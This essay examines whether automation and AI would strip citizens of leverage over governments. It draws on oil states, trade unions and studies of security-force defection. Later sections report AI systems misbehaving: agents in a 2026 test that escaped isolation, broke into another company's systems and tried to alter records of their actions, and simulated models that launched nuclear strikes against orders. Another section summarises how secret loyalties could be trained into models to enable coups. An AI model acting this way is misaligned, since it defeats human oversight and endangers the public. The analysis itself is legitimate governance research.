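Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13.5 percent of its economy, a larger share than in Ecuador or Indonesia, yet it remained a stable democracy. Drago and Laine attribute this to the institutions Norway had before it found oil. It had been a democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its government put the oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

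Norway gives some reason to think that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but it cannot show that they would survive if the government hardly needed citizens at all. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of Norwegian state revenue, and Norwegians staffed the ministries, hospitals and army throughout the oil years.

Undemocratic governments have used oil wealth very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in oil states spend on welfare when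 they face a credible threat of revolt.

Oman's record is hard to reconcile with Irwin and colleagues' claim that most of its citizens live in abject poverty. Oman also remained an autocracy while its hospitals improved, which shows that a government can treat people well without giving them power. That might reassure someone whose main concern is health care, but not someone who wants to form an opposition party.

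Drago and Laine doubt that even this outcome would last under advanced AI. A ruler who spends on welfare out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. They also have other reasons to expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop a productive population. Oil also pays for a state that people still have to run, while AI and robots could run the state as well.

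### Dependence without rights

A government's dependence on labor is not enough to protect the right to organize. The Soviet Union needed its workers as much as any Western government did, but it allowed only official unions, which answered to the Communist Party.

The model can account for this case. Suppose workers could withhold all of a country's output, but censorship and informers reduce the chance of agreement to 0.2 and fear reduces the share who act to 1 percent. The expected loss is then 0.2 percent of output. Because the model multiplies the three numbers, the expected loss is small whenever any one of them is close to zero, whether because people cannot organize or because they have little to withhold.

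The Soviet case is also some evidence against the more alarming forecasts. Governments that needed their workers to a similar degree have treated them very differently, so much of the difference must come from organization, law and politics. Those influences would not disappear as soon as machines replaced factory workers, but it is unclear how long they would last if ignoring them no longer hurt the government.

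### Leverage that does not come from work

Groups can also withhold things unrelated to labor. The table separates the forms of leverage that automation would directly reduce from those it would not.

| What people can withhold | Direct effect of automation | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Work for companies | Machines cover for strikers | Tasks that machines cannot do |
| Taxes on wages | AI profits may replace them | Taxes from people who still have jobs |
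| Service as soldiers, police or officials | Machines carry out more of the orders | The people who control and maintain the machines |
| Spending as consumers | Falls along with wages | Spending from savings, benefits or dividends |
| Votes | None | The full vote, if the government honors the result |
| Foreign trade and approval | None | Sanctions and lost investment |
| Property, including shares in AI | Its value may rise | Control of the asset, if courts protect ownership |

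These other forms of leverage could be enough to protect a right. In the opening example, machines reduced the expected loss from a strike to 1.6 percent of output, while the government stood to gain 5 percent by abolishing collective bargaining. If the government also expected to lose votes, trade or foreign loans that it valued at more than 3.4 percent of output, it would still leave the right alone.

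Retired people are the clearest example of a group with political influence that does not work. They cannot strike and few serve in the army, but elected governments often hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Younger workers also have reason to protect pensions, since they have parents and expect to retire themselves. Even so, the example counts against the idea that politicians neglect everyone whose labor they do not need.

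Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while losing much of their meaning. Politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, and governments would have less to lose by weakening the vote. The second point is stronger. If a government loses an election and refuses to leave office, somebody has to force it out. Until now, removing it has depended partly on whether soldiers and officials would obey a defeated leader. Votes could therefore keep their ordinary influence over budgets and laws long after automation had made them a less reliable protection against a leader who wanted to stay in power.

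Foreign pressure is less predictable because foreign governments have their own interests. Von Knebel cites a journalist's observation that Libyans were fairly well armed under Muammar al-Qaddafi but still needed NATO air power to overthrow him. Few movements can count on such help. A government that rents its AI from abroad would be more vulnerable to sanctions than one that owns its chips and power stations, so automation could increase foreign leverage over some countries while reducing their own citizens' leverage.

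### Taxing AI or spreading its ownership

If lost wages are the problem, governments could tax AI and share the money. Irwin and colleagues show why they may have to find a new source of revenue in any case. They cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise as a share of the economy:

L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labor's share of national income, and ε governs how strongly the taxable labor base responds to taxes. In the United States, labor's share has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century. At that share, if ε is 1, labor taxes could raise at most 37.5 percent of GDP. If labor's share fell to 10 percent, the maximum would fall to about 9 percent.

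Irwin and colleagues propose research on a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the small units of text that language models process and that companies use for billing. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a company that bought AI services as an input to its own products would not pay. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would get a share of the revenue and companies would gain less by moving profits abroad.

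A token tax could replace lost revenue, but it would not give citizens anything to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution by the state weakens democratic accountability if citizens come to live mainly on state support instead of paying taxes. A government funded by AI would no longer need its citizens' cooperation to raise revenue, and it could threaten to stop their payments. A family that lives on a monthly government payment may hesitate to join a banned march. Legal guarantees could reduce this danger, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

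It is also unclear why a government that no longer needed its people would share the money. Carvalho expects economic and political elites to have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Drago and Laine add that taxing AI heavily to pay for one could make a country fall behind its rivals. Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should adopt such taxes early, while they still have a reason to. This is sensible, but a later government could repeal the taxes or keep the proceeds.

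Broad ownership could give people more leverage than a payment if it came with control. Drago and Laine want people to have AI systems that serve them individually, and technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. If a cooperative's members owned data centers that supported a fifth of national output and could vote to shut them down, they would have as much to withhold as the union in the opening example. A citizen who only received dividends from a government fund would have no such power. The cooperative would still depend on courts and police to stop the government from seizing the data centers, and a few large buildings are easier to seize than the skills of several million workers.

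Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy, which would keep a few companies from controlling the supply of AI. If a government could choose among twenty suppliers, none of them could easily force concessions by threatening to withhold AI. But competition would not return any leverage to workers. It could even weaken the cooperative, because the government could replace the cooperative's computing power with another supplier's.

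### If automation is only partial

This assumes that AI can replace most workers, which may not happen soon or at all. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences (2026)*, a preprint, finds that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations and industries are vulnerable. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term, and Drago and Laine expect people to keep doing some physical work until robots improve.

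Partial automation could still remove a lot of leverage, since the government in the opening example needed machines for only three-eighths of the struck work. But it could also increase the leverage of the workers who remain. Imagine a port where machines have replaced 2,000 dockworkers but cannot run without 40 technicians. If the technicians walk out, the port closes, as it did when the dockworkers struck. Forty people can also reach agreement and watch one another far more easily than 2,000 can.

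Probably no one else would benefit. Organizations defend their own members first, as the pandemic disputes over schools illustrated. The technicians might use their position to raise their own pay while the government abolished collective bargaining for everyone else. The government could also buy the loyalty of 40 technicians for much less than that of the 2,000 people they replaced.

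## Trade unions when employers can replace strikers

Unions have defended political rights as well as wages, mostly by stopping work that someone powerful needed. In August 1980, workers occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, and strikes spread across Poland. The state owned almost all the workplaces, so the strikes hurt the government directly. The strikers demanded better pay, independent unions, the release of political prisoners and less censorship. The government accepted independent unions, and Solidarity, which the strikers formed, soon had close to ten million members.

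In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law, arrested Solidarity's leaders and later banned the union. Troops could break the strikes but could not run the shipyards and mines for years afterward. Solidarity survived underground, and after new strikes in 1988 the government agreed to negotiate and then to hold partly free elections in June 1989. The Soviet Union's unwillingness to intervene also contributed to this outcome.

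The UGTT, Tunisia's main union federation, called general strikes in February and July 2013, each after gunmen assassinated an opposition politician. It then joined an employers' federation, a human rights group and the bar association in brokering talks between the Islamist-led government and its opponents. In January 2014, the assembly adopted a new constitution and the government stepped aside for a caretaker cabinet. The UGTT could stop work in ministries, transport and mines, and it could also refuse to endorse a settlement.

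In August 2012, miners at Marikana, a South African platinum mine owned by Lonmin, went on strike without the backing of the established union, the National Union of Mineworkers. Many of them considered the union too close to the company and the governing party. On 16 August, police shot 34 of the strikers dead. The miners stayed out, strikes spread to other platinum and gold mines, and the president appointed a commission of inquiry. The miners won a raise from Lonmin by withholding their labor, but their leverage over the company had not protected them from the police.

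South Korean unions had less time to strike. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called a general strike to last until Yoon resigned. Its members probably contributed more by joining the mass protests than by striking. The protests continued until parliament impeached him on 14 December.

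Automation would have affected some of these unions more than others. If machines had built Poland's ships and dug South Africa's platinum, the strikers there would have had little labor to withhold. Korean union members could still have held mass protests, and the UGTT could still have brokered talks, though politicians may have listened to the UGTT partly because it could shut down the country with a strike.

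### Dues, wages and strikes

Automation weakens a union most directly by shrinking it. Suppose a union has 10,000 members who each pay $40 a month, and it spends $200,000 a month on offices, staff and lawyers. It can save the other $200,000 for strike pay. If automation eliminates half the members' jobs, the union's income falls to $200,000. It can still go to court, but it has nothing left to save for a long strike.

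Employers can also gain from machines they never buy. Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. If the employer has no alternative and they split the $20 gain evenly, the wage is $30. Now suppose a machine could do the same work for $28 an hour. The employer could make $12 without the worker, so only $8 of the gain remains to split, and the wage falls to $24.

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2021) builds this idea into a model of the American economy. Each employer with an unfilled job can either look for a worker or pay to automate the job. The option to automate makes an unfilled job less of a problem, so the employer can hold out for a lower wage. It also encourages companies to create more jobs, because a job they cannot fill is still worth something. The threat of automation can therefore hold down wages even while employment grows.

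In quarterly data from 1985 to 2018, the number of vacancies per unemployed person fluctuated about 37 times as much as wages did. The model, fitted to those data, reproduces that ratio, but without automation it produces a ratio of only about 9. The threat of automation could therefore help explain why wages rise so little when workers are scarce. This is indirect evidence about unions, since the workers in the model bargain individually, and other explanations might fit the same data.

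In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) combined a large US household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each job. He found that the threat of automation lowers wages even where employers have not automated. The effect was larger in labor markets with stronger unions, possibly because unions had raised wages there, leaving employers more room to cut them.

Machines can also keep a business running during a strike. Balcázar (2022) argues in *Unions and robots* that this makes strikes hurt the employer less, so workers gain less by joining a union. Employers have long used replacement workers in the same way. When American air traffic controllers defied a court order to end their strike in 1981, President Reagan fired them and banned them from federal service. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking colleagues kept planes flying. Training new controllers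 took years, but an employer that already used capable AI could quickly extend it to more work.

Employers might also use AI to identify organizers from messages on company systems and force them out before a union has enough members to protect them.

### What robots did to union membership

The best measurements of automation's effect on unions concern industrial robots, which spread through factories long before AI could do much office work. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Most of these countries have only national membership figures that are comparable, so the paper uses survey answers to estimate how likely each type of worker was to belong to a union, then uses census data on the mix of workers to estimate membership in each region.

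The researchers compared regions whose industries adopted many robots with other regions in the same country. Strong unions might lead companies to automate, so the researchers used worldwide advances in computing to isolate robot adoption that local unions had not caused. An increase of 17 robots per 100,000 workers lowered the share of workers in unions by about 0.18 percentage points, roughly half the average annual decline across these countries.

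Robots had this effect by shifting employment from heavily unionized industries, such as car manufacturing, to less unionized ones. Within the industries that adopted more robots, the share of workers in unions did not clearly fall. Agnolin and colleagues suggest that companies hired fewer people instead of laying off existing workers, who were more likely than new hires to be union members. A union can therefore represent the same share of a factory's workers even as their number falls.

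Haapanala, Parolin and Marx (2022), in *Blame the Robots?*, used much of the same survey data, added the United States, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 19 countries, workers in jobs at greater risk of automation were not significantly more likely to belong to unions, and exposure to automation was not significantly associated with changes in membership. The researchers also estimate that European membership would have fallen further if routine and industrial jobs had not declined, because teachers and health professionals were among the workers most likely to be members.

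The two studies disagree about whether workers moved into jobs with weaker unions. Both could be right about different places, because a region that replaces factory jobs with warehouse jobs will lose more union members than one that replaces them with jobs in schools and hospitals. Agnolin and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern when Chinese imports slightly reduced union membership in American manufacturing but increased it in health care and education.

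The European regional study is better designed to show cause and effect, but even by its estimate, robots are not the main reason for union decline. Membership began falling in most rich countries in the 1980s, but robots did not spread rapidly until the mid-1990s. Laws and institutions also matter. In Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where unions help run unemployment insurance, membership tends to be higher and to fall more slowly. Nearly half of American workers live in states that restrict unions' ability to collect dues.

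A small loss of members can reduce a union's political influence. Balcázar studied US congressional districts from 2004 to 2014, using robot adoption in Europe to isolate the effect of technology. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with about 700 fewer union members and smaller campaign contributions from workers. It also made the district's representative 1.3 or 2 percentage points less likely to vote with unions (his draft gives both figures). He attributes this mainly to lower membership and partly to unemployment.

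Balcázar found no effect of robots on strikes, which offers little support for his argument that automation makes strikes less useful. The argument could still be right, because unions might call as many strikes as before and win less from each. He also found no effect on public-sector unions, whose members do work that robots could not easily take over.

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* suggests that AI may particularly affect nonroutine jobs, which include much of the professional work where unions remain strong. But teachers and nurses supervise children and care for patients in person, so AI could take over their paperwork long before it could replace them in a strike.

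AI has not yet displaced enough workers to test this. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as a sign that AI has arguably begun to displace workers. They also say businesses are adopting AI quite slowly, even though existing models could partly substitute for people in much knowledge work.

### Contracts that limit automation

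Unions can use strikes to win protection against automation while strikes still work. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract with port employers in February 2025. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and protects jobs when ports introduce other new technology. Hollywood writers and actors also won limits on AI through their 2023 strikes. Studios could not require writers to use AI, could not count AI output as a writer's work, and generally needed an actor's consent to create a digital replica.

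A union that loses bargaining power keeps the terms of its contract only until the contract expires. If port machinery improves enough by 2030, the dockworkers will have to defend the same clause with a weaker strike threat. Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. A new studio that made films entirely with AI and employed no union members could ignore the Hollywood agreements, and it might take business from the studios that followed them.

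Legislation could cover such companies too. IPPR, a British think tank, proposes in *Strike while AI is hot* that employers should have to tell workers how they use AI and consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. IPPR also proposes a fund that individual workers could spend on union membership, training or legal help as they move between jobs. The fund could replace some of the dues that unions lose when members' jobs disappear, but it would not make strikes more effective.

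### Whether AI makes workers organize

Fear of losing a job can make a union more attractive. Haapanala and colleagues note that workers who feel threatened by automation tend to support policies that protect jobs, and that a union can find out what management plans to do with new technology. Finland's Industrial Union reports, however, that young men in industry think well of robots, which reduce physical effort and make their work more interesting. Finnish unions can therefore recruit both workers who want to share in the benefits of automation and workers who fear it.

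KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) lists AI among the new reasons for Silicon Valley's white-collar employees to organize. That interest may be hard to turn into membership. In *Robots restructuring and union retreat*, Agnolin and colleagues write that modern employment makes collective action harder even for people who want it, so they expect unions to keep weakening unless workers find new ways to organize in service jobs.

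The speed of job losses could matter as much as their number. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that sudden, widespread displacement might unite workers across countries against AI. Gradual displacement would give companies time to make small concessions, and workers who lost their jobs one at a time might blame themselves for not learning new skills. The two philosophers even consider letting automation proceed quickly to provoke a backlash, although they concede that mass unemployment could lead to authoritarian rule. Such a government would probably attack the unions their plan depends on.

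In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model why workers may fail to unite. Illustrators who lose work this year need support from accountants who might lose theirs in five years. The accountants will give it only if they take the threat seriously, care enough about the future and think resistance can succeed.

In the model, a movement with a fixed amount of strength fights a series of battles, and dividing it leaves each part weaker. Suppose the opposing side is twice as strong and has two parts. By the model's formula, a united workers' movement wins a third of the time. Its chance of winning falls to 20 percent if it splits into two parts and to about 11 percent if it splits into three.

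These numbers depend on the assumption that each part fights alone, so they illustrate the danger of division without measuring it. A federation that already includes both illustrators and accountants would have an advantage because it could ask all members to contribute before they knew whose jobs would go first.

### Coal, oil and data centers

A small union can be powerful if its members can interrupt an essential supply. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell attributes the rise of workers' power partly to how coal was mined and transported. Miners worked underground, away from supervisors, and coal traveled through a few railway lines and docks. Workers along this route could cut off much of a country's energy, and Mitchell argues that they used this power to win political rights and welfare programs.

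Oil required fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced many railway workers, and tankers could change course if a strike closed a port. Oil workers still had some leverage. Their 1978 strike in Iran cut off most of the shah's export income and helped bring down his government.

The most advanced AI chips come from a few plants, mainly in Taiwan, so their supply chain somewhat resembles coal's. But the plants are already highly automated, and Samsung Electronics reported no disruption to production when its largest union struck in South Korea in July 2024. Chips also last for years, so although a long strike could slow the growth of AI, data centers that already had chips would keep running.

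Electricity workers could have a faster effect, because a data center cannot store enough power to run for long. But they would have trouble aiming a strike at AI alone, since the same grid supplies homes and hospitals, which is why governments often restrict strikes in essential services. Companies can also build their own power stations. Data center technicians could target AI more precisely, but there are few of them at each site, and a company can often move computing work to another site, much as an oil company can redirect a tanker.

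Many other people who work for AI companies have no choke point. About 14,000 security guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorized a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for contractors. A strike could make the offices harder to run, but it would do little to stop the AI models, which run in data centers.

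### The people who build AI

AI researchers may have more leverage than anyone else in the industry, and they could use it to protect other people's rights, for example by refusing to build tools for mass surveillance. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely calls them irreplaceable for now, but points out that they are trying to automate their own work and could lose their leverage before everyone else does.

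Google employees have protested military contracts with mixed results. In 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone surveillance, some resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. In 2026, only about 600 signed a petition against letting the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work, and the company kept the deal, as Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* recounts. Lovely names six other companies that reached similar deals, so the Pentagon would have lost little if Google had refused.

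After the petition failed, staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, turned to a union. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98 percent backed the move in a vote of Communication Workers Union members there. They wanted Google to restore its promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, and to give them a personal right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Staff also considered "research strikes", stopping work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Such a strike would hurt Google slowly, because the existing Gemini would keep running.

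*Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied to a government arbitration body for a formal ballot. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. By 1 December, the unions were approaching a vote that could let them negotiate for 1,200 people, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Two employees who supported the campaign would speak to her only anonymously.

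In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a larger group of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A walkout at a single laboratory would not solve this collective action problem among companies.

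The letter shows that many AI workers can agree on a public request, but it is a poor test of their leverage. The signatories did not threaten to stop work, and they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and research leaders at OpenAI and Meta. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused some training that month, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach by its own AI agents had forced the pause.

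Even the signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google signatory who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, valued the letter for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That helped with the coordination problem, but a real test of the signatories' leverage would be refusing to train a model that their employers wanted to release.

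They may not have long to try, since they wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI did nine-tenths of that research, a walkout might slow it by only a tenth. But if the remaining tenth still required people, for example to decide which results to trust, those people could stop the work, like the technicians at the automated port. However, they would probably be senior researchers and founders who own shares in the company. A right to refuse projects, such as the one DeepMind staff want, would also lose its force once the company could finish those projects without the staff who refused.

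## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders

A government can often wait out a strike, but it can fall within days if its soldiers and police stop obeying. Defection here means that soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out a ruler's orders. Unarmed crowds cannot defeat an army, but soldiers may defect because they have relatives in the crowd, fear prosecution if the government falls, or can see that the marchers have no weapons.

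Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* explains why unarmed movements might have an advantage in winning over soldiers and officials. Soldiers have less to fear from joining a peaceful crowd than from surrendering to guerrillas, who might kill or torture them. Violence against unarmed people can also backfire by outraging the public and dividing the government's supporters.

### Campaigns from 1900 to 2006

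To test this, Stephan and Chenoweth collected data on 323 campaigns, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only when the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. In nonviolent campaigns, such defections multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46. Stephan and Chenoweth describe these campaigns as 46 times more likely to succeed, but the probability of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If a campaign without defections has a one in five chance of success, and partial successes are ignored, its odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 46 gives 11.5 to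 1, or a 92 percent chance, which is less than five times the original chance.

The association is very strong, but it does not show that defections caused the victories. Soldiers may desert a ruler because he is already losing, and the data include any defection up to the end of the campaign. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. They also worry that their list overrepresents successful movements, because movements that governments crushed early leave few records.

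Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to make defection by soldiers and police more likely, but found no statistically significant effect. Defections occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without a mass refusal by soldiers or police. In some of those cases, civil servants or other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as Stephan and Chenoweth suggest happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A government that automated only its army could still face that kind of refusal.

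Foreign help seems to be a poor substitute for defection. Neither international sanctions nor open support from foreign states measurably affected whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded, although the data omit quieter diplomatic pressure. The data also omit movements with narrower aims, such as the American civil rights movement. The success rates may not apply to campaigns that defend a single right, because a government may give way more easily over one right than over its own survival.

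### The 3.5 percent figure

Chenoweth also noticed that every campaign in the data that drew more than 3.5 percent of the population had succeeded. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) told a wide audience that protests of this size had never failed. In the United States, 3.5 percent would be about 11 million people.

Chenoweth has since qualified the claim in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024). The figure describes past movements and does not guarantee future success. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it, and organization and leadership probably matter as much as numbers. In a passage quoted by Commons Library, Chenoweth adds that a huge crowd is usually a sign of much broader support. Organizers who drew a huge crowd without that support could not expect the same result.

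Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks when 3.5% of a population could protest peacefully. A government that has already lost much of its control may be unable to stop them from gathering, in which case the turnout is partly a result of the government's weakness.

Bahrain is the clearest exception. The uprising that began there in 2011 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Most of the protesters came from the Shia majority, while the Sunni monarchy had recruited few Shia into its security forces and many Sunnis from abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces. The protesters therefore had few personal ties to the people facing them, and they would have none to a force of machines. Stephan and Chenoweth note that religious, cultural and linguistic differences between a movement and its opponents may reduce the movement's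 leverage.

### Manila, February 1986

Ferdinand Marcos, who had governed the Philippines since 1965, called an early presidential election for February 1986. During the official count, about thirty of the government's computer operators walked out, saying the published totals did not match their own. Marcos declared himself the winner anyway. His opponent, Corazon Aquino, led a rally of 2 million people, roughly 3.5 percent of the population, and called for civil disobedience.

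Defense Minister Juan Ponce Enrile and a group of disaffected officers had been planning to attack the presidential palace. When Marcos discovered the plan, they barricaded themselves in two military camps, where General Fidel Ramos joined them. At the urging of Manila's archbishop, hundreds of thousands of unarmed people stood between the camps and Marcos's tanks, and the tanks turned back. A marine colonel who had orders to shell one camp kept reporting that he was still positioning his guns. Helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed and joined them.

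The mutiny spread across the country. The US government, which had supported Marcos for years, made clear that it would no longer pay to keep him in power, and he left on 25 February. Communist guerrillas had fought him for years without provoking a similar mutiny in the army.

The computer operators refused by publicizing what they had seen, the tank crews by stopping, and the colonel by stalling without openly disobeying. They did not need a common plan, and each refusal made the next one safer.

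The case also shows that refusal does not always protect rights. The officers the crowd protected had been plotting a coup, and the independence that lets soldiers spare protesters also lets them overthrow an elected government. Some people might reasonably prefer an army that never disobeyed, if they could be sure who would command it.

### What automation would remove

If software had counted the votes in Manila, no operators could have walked out. An autonomous tank would have stopped for the nuns in its path only if somebody had designed it to. An automated gun would not have delayed firing.

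Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways security forces limit a government. The government cannot do too much harm to its soldiers or the communities they come from, because the army could overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both limits.

Replacing people with machines would also make secrets easier to keep. Suppose an illegal operation needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If machines reduce the number of people to 20, that chance rises to 82 percent. People actually influence one another, so leaks and refusals tend to come in waves, but a wave needs enough people to start and spread.

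Officials limit a government in similar ways. A tax inspector can warn a journalist, and a clerk can deliberately lose a file. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI administrators would not build their own power bases, take bribes or challenge a policy out of personal conviction. Replacing officials with AI would benefit the public by reducing bribery, but it would also remove clerks who object to unlawful orders.

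Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used far simpler software, gives some idea of how this could work. From 2016 the government used averaged income data to demand repayments from welfare recipients, and it dropped most of the checks that staff had made by hand. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Some staff warned that the debts were wrong, but they were easier to ignore because the system no longer required them to approve each one. People could still challenge the debts in court, and the government abandoned the method in 2019 after a legal challenge. It later repaid or canceled debts for more than 400,000 people.

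### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if a small group no longer needs other people's cooperation to seize power. They identify three dangers. A head of government or company could make AI systems loyal to him instead of to the institution he leads. Someone with access to the training process could give systems a secret loyalty that persists after armies and other organizations adopt them. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

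Secret loyalties in AI systems would differ most from past defections. An officer who wants to subvert an army today has to recruit other officers, any of whom might report him. By inserting a hidden loyalty into a widely used model, a developer would make every copy loyal at once, possibly years before using them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against AI that would assist a coup, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

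Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also warn that automating important state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize or keep power. They expect this in the longer run and describe the possible effects as uncertain. Davidson coauthored this paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea. Both rely mainly on reasoning about what future systems could do, since no one has yet carried out a coup with machines in place of soldiers.

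### What governments use today

Armed forces already use AI to find targets, fly drones and sort intelligence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that defense contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps of an attack. The US military is developing a system to combine information from all its forces and use AI to speed up commanders' decisions. In 2025, however, government auditors were still recommending that the military create a framework to guide spending and measure progress.

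Von Knebel writes that automated weaponry is already in use in Gaza. The press investigation he cites describes Lavender, software that identified people as possible targets for Israeli strikes. Officers still approved the strikes, reportedly after as little as twenty seconds in some cases. An officer can in principle still refuse, but has little chance of finding a reason to in twenty seconds.

Military drones are still some way from being able to hold a capital without soldiers, because people load, launch and repair most of them. Surveillance and paperwork are closer to full automation, because software alone can search camera footage or draft official letters. People in those jobs are also well placed to discover and leak wrongdoing, so automating the work could make a government harder to expose long before it could do without troops.

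### The people and companies a ruler would still need

Machines need fuel, ammunition, spare parts, networks and repairs, and the people who provide them could refuse to work. But they would be less able than soldiers to stop a massacre. A tank crew can stop its tank immediately by refusing to advance, while a strike by mechanics would not stop the tanks until they broke down, and a crackdown may last only a few days. A ruler could also buy these workers' loyalty, as with the technicians at the automated port.

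Outside suppliers might be harder to control. A company that can update or switch off a government's AI systems could refuse to support a crackdown, but it could also demand favors or build in the secret loyalties that worry Davidson and his coauthors. Either way, the public would have little influence over the company's executives.

Fully autonomous weapons may also spread beyond governments, and von Knebel cites a forecast that they will become widely available to other groups within two decades. That might make rulers more cautious, but it would help criminals and terrorists as well as democratic movements. It would also favor armed resistance, which succeeded less often than nonviolent resistance in Stephan and Chenoweth's data.

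A would-be dictator also cannot rely on AI systems to obey. In 2026, OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation. Instead, they communicated with one another, gained internet access without permission, broke into another company's systems and tried to alter records of what they had done. Chan and colleagues use this incident to show how AI systems might escape human control. If a ruler replaced his army with such systems and lost control of them, he could not easily use people to regain it.

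This may deter a cautious ruler, but it offers protesters little protection, because an AI system that disobeys may not be acting out of concern for anyone. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which researchers gave language models the roles of military or political leaders. In one study of 12 recent models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisors' commands. The colonel in Manila, by contrast, disobeyed to avoid killing people. Developers are also working to make AI more obedient, so any protection from its unreliability may be temporary.

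### Training AI to refuse unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, its developers could try to make it able to refuse orders, as people can. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users want them to break the law. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their user but indifferent to the law. Such an agent might have neither the fear of prison nor the conscience that can make a human henchman hesitate. They argue that the law could impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and that these duties matter especially when agents exercise government power.

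Law-following AI agents could be better than soldiers at refusing orders in one respect. A soldier who refuses alone risks a court-martial or worse, so many wait to see what others do. Copies of a law-following system would not have this collective action problem, because they would all respond to the same order in much the same way. But a ruler who gained control of the system could retrain every copy at once, whereas he would have to persuade or replace soldiers one by one.

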